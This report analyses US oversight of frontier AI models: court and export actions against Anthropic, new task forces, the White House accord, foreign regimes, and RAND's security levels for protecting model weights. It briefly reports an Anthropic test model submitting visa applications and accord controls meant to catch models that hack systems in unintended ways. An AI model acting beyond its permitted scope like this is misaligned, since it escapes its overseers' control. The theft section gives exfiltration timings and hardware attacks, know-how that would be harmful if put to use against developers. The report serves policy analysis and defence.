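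The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can enforce the FASCSA designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

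The appeals court's reasoning matters more to other developers than Anthropic's lost sales. Every developer trains its own models and can supply new versions, so the Pentagon could call almost any of them a risk on the same grounds. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling may have extended a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers to domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Refusing to let the NSA test a model might give the government another reason to distrust a developer, although the Anthropic case was about limits on use, not testing. The financial cost could be high. Anthropic estimated that the original measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they lasted, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries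 about them.

### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department acted faster than the Pentagon had. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the testing order, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Halts Foreign Accesss To Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (Ranasinghe, 2026).

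Under the "deemed exports" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. A company that sells accounts online seldom knows its customers' nationality, so it is difficult to apply a ban to foreigners alone. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, Americans included. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they now needed to check their users' nationality.

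Anthropic's statement attributed the directive only to "national security authorities". BIS normally acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to require licences for sensitive technology. The letter that ended the suspension is consistent with BIS having used that Act. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling the company on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. So for 18 days an American developer needed a government licence before a foreigner could use its newest products.

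Commerce had let a few approved organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The word could mean a new filter, further training or a promise about customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension removed a danger.

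The Center for American Progress treats the suspension as an implicit threat to other developers and accuses the administration of punishing companies that do not comply with its requests, though it concedes that the suspension may have been legitimate. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused a test. The company had a testing agreement with CAISI, and it could not have declined the NSA's framework because the agencies did not finish it until August. The suspension suggests that a company's cooperation does not protect it from the government's other powers.

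Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to the limited release of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI made the decision under pressure from the administration, although the company said the administration had made a request. Outsiders cannot know how much the fate of Fable influenced OpenAI's answer, but the subject very likely came up.

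### What companies gain by taking part

Developers have reasons besides fear to volunteer. A developer that joins the review learns early whether officials are worried about its model, while it can still change the model or the launch plan. The developer also helps choose the trusted partners, which are likely to include future customers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that this choice could affect competition, since some companies would get the best models before their rivals.

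The label "covered frontier model" may help sales. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity services, including covered frontier models. An official finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking also means it is good at discovering flaws to repair. The Congressional Research Service lists closer security cooperation with defence and civilian agencies as another benefit.

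These benefits come with legal risks. A company that passes information about vulnerabilities to the government's clearinghouse might later face a litigant's demand for the same records. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information gives some protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims, but Ropes & Gray advises companies to check that what they share qualifies. A foreign developer would also have to explain to its own government why it had let an American spy agency examine its model.

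### Licensing in fact?

Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in Lawfare in October. His Center for American Progress article sets out the case at greater length. He accepts that no single step creates a licence, but argues that together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. His best evidence is the suspension of Fable, followed by OpenAI's limited release and the administration's "green light" for GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

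Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the "voluntary" system to shape the release of two models within weeks of the order. He is largely right about those weeks, but his evidence predates the NSA's framework. Commerce used export law to stop Anthropic's models, and OpenAI accepted a request. These events show what officials can do to a release, but not that the review that began in August works as a licence.

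The clause in the order that rules out mandatory licensing counts against Conner's argument, though perhaps less than the administration would like. According to Just Security, the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a permit system lawfully, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without one. The clause therefore gave up a power that the order could not have conferred anyway, and it did not change export law, which is an existing statute.

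Another objection is that models do reach the public without review. This is true of open-weight models, which the framework exempts, and a licensing system that ignored them would have a large gap. There is no good evidence on whether officials would let a developer release one of the strongest closed models without review, because no leading developer is publicly known to have declined the review and then released a covered model.

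Developers could also feel pressure to join without any official threatening them. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become a standard of care once most of an industry has joined. If criminals used an unreviewed model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer had skipped a review that its rivals accepted. The developer might lose the lawsuit even though the order allowed it to refuse.

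Section 3 provides no published criteria, deadline, reasons for a refusal or way to appeal, all of which developers would at least get under an ordinary licensing law. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying after the June suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Both proposals are closer to a real licence than the current arrangement is.

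The administration in effect has a veto that it can sometimes improvise. Its most effective use so far, the June directive, was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic cut off everyone to comply. A developer that verified nationality could have kept its American customers. If developers follow Greenberg Traurig's advice and build such checks, export controls will become less useful for stopping a release at home but easier to impose, because officials will no longer have to shut out American users along with foreign ones.

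## How supervision is divided, in the United States and elsewhere

The NSA's review covers only hacking and excludes open-weight models. Several other bodies handle the rest. In the autumn of 2026, without a new law, the administration signed an accord with six companies, formed a task force under the Director of National Intelligence and set up a unit at the Justice Department. By then CAISI, the civilian centre that was testing models before these efforts began, had lost its director and stopped publishing.

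### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. It coordinates federal work on AI and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who runs technology at the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists two outside participants, the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

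The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the Force's 120-day deadline from that meeting, so its report is due on 12 February 2027. The report is to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. The White House has not published the charter, but the Wall Street Journal obtained it. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays the Journal's account, in which the government leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The Force is to recommend improvements agencies can make under existing powers. Its work can continue past the 120 days or pass to a permanent agency.

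The task force divided up its work at its first meeting. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees. Michael's covers reporting and response and is to design a way for developers to notify the government of breaches, Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead a separate group on the White House accord. The task force also ordered a study, which Sacks will lead, from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the study covers cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability".

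The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Force's power therefore comes from the jobs its members already hold. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and sue a company that misleads its customers. It might argue, for example, that a developer deceived the public by promising outside audits and never holding them, though nobody has made that argument about the accord.

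The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In the week of the meeting, the Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Clayton has otherwise been conciliatory. He expects controls to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve handle risk in finance. He now lacks those agencies' power to compel cooperation. The SEC, which he once chaired, can make a financial firm open its books, and a bank cannot decline an examination by the Federal Reserve.

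Two of the appointments also raise doubts about impartiality. Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic a supply-chain risk while he was negotiating its contract, and he is now designing the channel through which Anthropic would admit its mistakes. Sacks opposed the longer government review in the May draft of the executive order, and he will now lead the study of the risks. Both men know the industry well, which is presumably why Trump chose them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects instead that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress. She is right that a body that rests on a president's announcement can be ended as quickly as it was created.

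### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He calls it "morally binding", and no court could enforce it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments, which the text calls "layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for skills in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways.
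- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any faults.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

The auditor reports its findings to the board, and nothing in the four commitments entitles the government to see them. The commitments also don't address theft. A company could keep every promise in the accord while a foreign spy copied its weights, because the controls are designed to catch a misbehaving model.

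Auditing a company's accounts works because someone else has written the accounting rules, but the accord has no equivalent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The companies promised only to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices.

On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies and set dates. As CNA (2026) reported, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same day. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will publish a roadmap for their technical controls by the end of December and coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The auditors will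 start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against, and the audited companies will write those standards. The Force's report is due twelve days after the January deadline, so it can include little evidence of whether the controls work.

The accord and the testing agreements cover different sets of companies. Microsoft agreed to let CAISI test its models but is not among the accord's six signatories, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among CAISI's five developers. The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump also signed the accord, although he has rejected calls for more regulation on the grounds that it would hold America back against China.

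### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, separate from Clayton's. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead it and report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is meant to protect American AI from foreign states and people working for them, transnational criminal groups, and individuals or companies committing fraud. Blanche described it as a way to work with Clayton.

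Clayton needs such a partner because the DNI has no police powers. Even when intercepted messages show that someone is stealing a developer's code, they are often hard to use as evidence, because a defendant has the right to challenge the case against him and the NSA will not want to reveal how it intercepted the messages. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. If no adequate summary is possible, prosecutors may have to drop a charge to keep the secret.

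The new unit treats developers mainly as victims of crime. Its authority over corporate fraud might cover a developer that lied about its product, but poor security for model weights is usually not a federal crime.

### CAISI's money, leaders and silence

CAISI does its testing on $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's budget would employ forty people and leave nothing for computing power. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

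The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were then asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. The claim fits The Information's earlier report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior people out of the Commerce Department. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will set policy, and other critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry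 dislikes. The opposing view is that staff closer to the president may get more attention and a larger budget. This is plausible, because the Commerce Department has secured little of either for them. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the signed order, unlike the May draft, includes the commerce secretary among the officials to be consulted.

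The reporting line would matter less if the centre still published its test results, because readers could compare them with those of British or academic testers and notice if an American model scored suspiciously well. Without published results, readers would have to rely on leaks to learn of such a problem.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testing is for when the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that a company can limit the access of an evaluator it hires or replace it with a more agreeable one. A company can also refuse government testers, at least formally, but it cannot switch to a more lenient government.

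### What intelligence agencies and civilian testers can each do

If a model finds a flaw in a common make of internet router during testing, a civilian tester can measure how quickly the model found it and how many routers are at risk. The NSA may also know from its spying that a Chinese group is already using the flaw, and which power companies the group has broken into. The agency can then judge whether the model has given attackers something new. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can do this reliably, because it depends on secret information about what attackers can already do.

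Intelligence agencies' knowledge also helps protect model code. An agency that reads a foreign hacking group's messages can tell a developer that the group has obtained an engineer's password, while a civilian office would learn of the theft only after somebody noticed it. The Decoder reported that CAISI's newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, so CAISI can use some of the agencies' knowledge, but it would still depend on what they chose to share.

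An intelligence agency that knows of a router flaw may want to keep it secret and use it. The NSA takes part in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the American government's formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying. A civilian tester that doesn't work for spies has little reason to keep a flaw secret. American intelligence agencies also have fewer AI researchers to recruit from, because security clearances are limited to citizens, with rare exceptions, and a large share of AI researchers in the United States are foreigners.

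If a civilian tester publishes its methods, outsiders can correct its mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps), told the Associated Press that testers of flight-booking agents used to check only whether the final booking was right, so they missed serious mistakes the agents made along the way. A classified benchmark could have the same defect for years, because the people most likely to notice it would never see the benchmark.

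Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects that an arrangement led by Clayton and Michael makes model safety a national security matter, to be decided in secret, and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His objection is only partly fair to the Force, since Ferguson's committee deals with consumer protection and the final report must discuss civil liberties. It is fairer to the testing, because the NSA's benchmark would not detect a model that gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others, and the agency has no expertise in the subject.

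Unlike the NSA, CAISI should be able to offer open methods, staff without clearances and results that a foreign hospital can read. It currently offers very little of this, so Americans have an active tester that works in secret and a civilian one that discloses little more.

### Britain, the European Union and China

The British, European and Chinese arrangements differ from the American one mainly in who controls the testing and what a developer may refuse.

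| | Who tests | Who protects developers | Who publishes | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA for hacking, in secret; CAISI for several dangers | NSA, FBI and CISA, mostly by agreement | Developers; CAISI until 2026 | No federal duty to submit a model or to secure its weights |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ); National Protective Security Authority (part of MI5) | AI Security Institute | No test. Buyers must report some takeovers of AI firms |
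| European Union | Developers; the AI Office can run its own tests | Developers themselves; each country's security services | Developers, mostly in summary | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for the largest models |
| China | Developers, under the internet regulator's rules | Ministry of State Security, police | The regulator lists approved services | Assessment and registration of public chatbots; help for the intelligence services |

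Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry, but GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, has had ties to it from the start. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, four months before Lutnick made a similar change to the name of its American counterpart. The government said the institute would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public and businesses. The institute and the centre also work with universities in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024.

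In Britain, intelligence agencies advise a civilian body, which runs the tests and reports many of the results, as it did with Zero Energy. It had roughly $80 million a year for this work, according to the Associated Press comparison. Its weakness is that it depends on consent. Most of the models it wants to see belong to American companies, and no British law obliges them to hand over a model before release. The institute has a reason to be tactful about its results because it needs these companies to let it test their next models, but its willingness to publish alarming results suggests that it has not been very tactful so far.

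The European Union has gone furthest in making security a legal duty. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. The developer of such a model must:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will;
- test the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce the risks it finds;
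- report serious incidents;
- give the model and the physical equipment it runs on adequate protection against cyberattack.

These duties cover open-weight models above the threshold, which the American framework exempts. They also apply to American companies that sell in Europe. The AI Office, a civilian department of the Commission, supervises compliance. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model with access that may extend to source code, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

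The EU's AI Office cannot warn a developer about who is planning to attack it. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so France and Germany have their own intelligence services, but the Commission has nothing like the NSA. The Commission can penalise a company for poor defences after a theft that a national service might have foreseen. It is also hard to judge whether protection is "adequate" without knowing what the best attackers can do. The American government has that knowledge, but developers have no general security duty for it to enforce. Protecting a developer from a determined state would probably require both the knowledge and an enforceable duty.

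China requires more of AI developers than the others do, though its mandatory tests address a different concern. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess public chatbots and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. Technical guidance from 2024 told developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Much of it concerns banned political content, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking hospitals.

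The Ministry of State Security, which handles both foreign spying and domestic counter-espionage, can call on any of these companies. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require makers of software and network equipment to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how such reports reach the security ministry, whose hackers could use the flaws before anyone fixes them. The US Treasury's clearinghouse for flaws is voluntary, but the NSA's involvement in the wider scheme will lead some foreign companies to suspect that the agency uses reported flaws in the same way.

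Chinese officials have also tried to restrict AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that the visitors would reveal secrets. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had to hand over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither established that the Ministry of State Security had given the orders.

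Such limits make some sense for companies that publish their weights, because the secrets left to steal are the training methods and the plans for the next model, which researchers can remember and take abroad. But researchers miss conferences and job offers abroad, and the companies may struggle to hire people who value both. Clayton and the NSA have no comparable power over a private company's staff, so they have to rely on the developer to keep its secrets from leaking through its employees or its network.

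## How weights and code are protected from theft

Defences that stop criminals can fail against a foreign intelligence service, so calling a developer "secure" means little without naming the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, therefore defines five security levels by the kinds of attacker each should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. They estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one and what it would take to stop them.

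### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone and hope | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, stronger encryption, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
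| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. Higher levels add more layers because a state may know of software flaws that the software's makers have not found. An attacker who uses such a flaw to get through one layer still has to get through the next.

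SL4 and SL5 differ in the attacker's priorities as much as in its skill. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of the SL5 type, for which a dedicated team may build tools for a single target. The same agency can therefore mount either type, depending on how badly its government wants the model, which a developer has no good way to find out by itself.

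The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Public evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because successful state operations tend to stay secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

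RAND's lists cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage, and RAND did not intend them as a compliance standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a standard for AI data centres at the top security level. They want it to be easy to update and to reduce productivity as little as possible.

### What developers say they can stop

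Anthropic gave one of the more specific public accounts in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a security standard called ASL-3. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most of the company's own employees. It does not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or states that target the company with newly developed attacks. Anthropic's target for insiders was therefore lower than that of RAND's SL3, which makes no such exception.

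Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels. Its 2025 versions recommend roughly SL2 for a model that gives serious help with hacking or with weapons of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists types of control, such as layered defences and audits, but does not match them to RAND's categories of attacker.

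These documents state goals, which a company can revise much faster than it can rebuild a data centre. They don't show what security the companies have achieved. No developer publicly states its present level, so the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate for the industry. According to the same talk, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. A developer that allows this does not meet SL2, regardless of its other defences.

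### The main defences

Keeping fewer copies is the cheapest improvement. The imagined company in the first section had dozens of copies of its model, and a thief would need only the worst-guarded one. At SL2 and above, a developer either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3 and above, staff run experiments on the weights through software that never gives them access to the file itself.

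RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less when software lets researchers run a model without reading its weights, because they can then steal much less.

Confidential computing protects weights while they are in use, when they are most exposed. Companies routinely encrypt files on disks and in transit between data centres, but a chip ordinarily has to work on decrypted weights, which anyone who controls the machine can read. This technique keeps the weights encrypted in the computer's memory, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area. A separate key server releases the key only after it receives proof that the chip is running the approved software, so a hacker who has changed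 the software does not get the key.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial use with large models. It is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, extracted secrets that confidential computing was meant to protect. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company therefore still depends on that company's guards and technicians. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the government prioritize research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware.

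An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so a hacker abroad cannot reach it directly. This suits weights in storage, but customers need to reach a commercial model over the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because nobody had worked out how to run a public service with that degree of isolation.

Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described an SL5 building for running trained models that engineers could construct today with proven technology. The design relies on data diodes, which physically restrict data to one direction. Questions enter through one link and answers leave through another, and engineers can limit the capacity of both links and inspect what passes through. The operators must accept fixed software, few connections and strict limits on who may enter. RAND recommends such buildings for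 national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit intelligence analysis better than a public chatbot that is updated every few weeks.

An attacker who takes over a computer can usually switch off its software protections, so RAND recommends that, from SL4, physical devices enforce the most important rules, including the limit on outgoing data. It also recommends developing an AI version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that lets banks use secret keys without seeing them. The AI version would run a model and return its answers but have no function for releasing the weights. Guards and searches are also part of physical security, because they can stop someone from bringing in a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

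Strong protection of the weights does little against distillation, because a rival needs only the model's outputs. RAND's SL3 limits the number of questions from one account, but a patient rival can open many accounts.

### How long a theft takes

Weights are large files, so limiting outgoing data makes them slower to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The table shows how long it would take to send those weights, and two smaller targets, over a fast connection and a slow one.

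| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| Weights compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 1.4 hours | 5.8 days |
| Code store | 500 megabytes | 5 seconds | about 8 minutes |
| A written training recipe | 100 kilobytes | a thousandth of a second | a tenth of a second |

The slow connection gives the security team time to respond. If an alarm goes off when the copying starts and the team needs a day to investigate, a thief on the fast connection will have finished long before then. A thief on the slow connection will have about 9% of the weights, too few for the model to run properly. Compressing the weights halves the copying time but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

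The limit is harder to apply to a popular product. A service that produces a trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, at about four bytes each, sends out four terabytes of text daily, four times the size of the weights. The developer could divide the service into a hundred sections and limit each to 1 megabyte a second, which leaves room for busy hours. A thief who controlled one section would still need 11.6 days to copy the weights, but one who controlled all hundred could send a different part through each and finish in 2.8 hours. The developer also sometimes has to move the weights, for instance to a new data centre before a launch, which requires an exception to the limit that a thief would try to use.

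RAND's report describes a "heated debate" among its experts about limits on how much data can leave a system. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, their value seems to depend on where the developer puts them. A cluster that only trains models needs to send out very little data, so a strict limit causes little disruption. The limit on servers that answer the public has to be loose, and the developer needs other defences as well. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind with ASL-3.

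### Code and ideas

A data-transfer limit that delays the theft of weights by eleven days delays the theft of code by only eight minutes, too little time for most security teams to react. Access to code is also harder to restrict, because engineers need to read and change it all day, whereas most people who use the weights never need to see them.

Ideas are even harder to protect. RAND's 2024 report noted that a model's architecture, the design of how its parts fit together, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to techniques and know-how, and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. Those that rely on people and careless procedures worried the experts at every level of attacker. An employee can unknowingly give away a method in a conference talk or a chat with a friend.

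Such ideas are worth a lot of money. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $300 million would cost a little over $100 million with the next year's methods. A rival that steals the methods can apply them to every model it builds afterwards, provided it has the chips, whereas stolen weights give it one model that will be out of date within a year or so.

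The main defence for ideas is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what they need for their part of the work. A researcher working on training data might not know what the architecture team has discovered, and so could not reveal the whole method, whether bribed or careless. The lower levels of the scale require little more than good industry practice, and the third requires measures such as classifying documents and dividing up the network. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to reduce productivity more than the equivalent measures for weights, because they affect researchers' daily work. AI researchers often make progress by hearing what a colleague on another team has tried, and strict compartments would prevent many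 of those conversations.

A developer can choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its ideas. This makes sense if the developer fears misuse of a dangerous finished model more than competition from a rival. It makes less sense against a state with enough chips to train an equivalent model from stolen ideas.

### Help from the agencies

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 covers some of what companies cannot easily do alone. The White House memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA's AI Security Center to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, which meant by 3 October 2026. It lists what the agencies may offer:

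- intelligence about threats;
- joint AI red-team exercises;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone;
- better physical and digital security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

Threat intelligence is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If an agency gave a developer the names of servers that a foreign group uses for its attacks, the developer could block them the same day. The agency would have to remove anything that reveals how it got the names, or the developer would need an employee with a security clearance. The NSA already offers defence contractors free services, including a filter that stops their computers from connecting to known malicious addresses. IAPS wants the AI Security Center to extend this kind of partnership, with voluntary threat detection and analysis, to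 frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights.

RAND's SL4 calls for testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies. Few private firms employ many such people, and joint exercises could fill that gap. An NSA team posing as a foreign intelligence service could test whether the imagined one-terabyte copy would set off an alarm. However, the memorandum's phrase "joint AI red-team exercises" could also mean attempts to make a model misbehave, from which a developer would learn much less about theft.

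The help depends on funding, and section 4(c) does not oblige a company to fix the weaknesses an exercise reveals. The agencies have to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a developer might hear from several of them about the same data centre. The memorandum does not require them to announce a partnership, so one could be working well without the public knowing.

The cooperation officials have publicised mostly concerns dangers other than theft, such as models that are good at hacking or that misbehave during training. A developer could use some of the monitoring promised in the White House accord to detect theft if it chose to.

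### What Congress has required

Section 6601 of the defence act for 2026 requires the NSA to write security guidance, which developers do not have to follow. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to draw up cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, including weights and source code, and to apply them to suppliers through contract rules. These requirements apply only to developers that sell to the military, for whom they could become the nearest American equivalent of the European Union's duty to protect the largest models.

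By December 2026 Congress was working on the next defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to use it for stricter controls on exports of AI chips to China. These controls also limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. A thief with one terabyte of weights can run the model for a few users on a modest set of chips, but needs many thousands of chips to offer it to a whole army or to train a successor. The controls do less against a spy agency that wants the model for a small team of hackers.

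### The case for state-level protection

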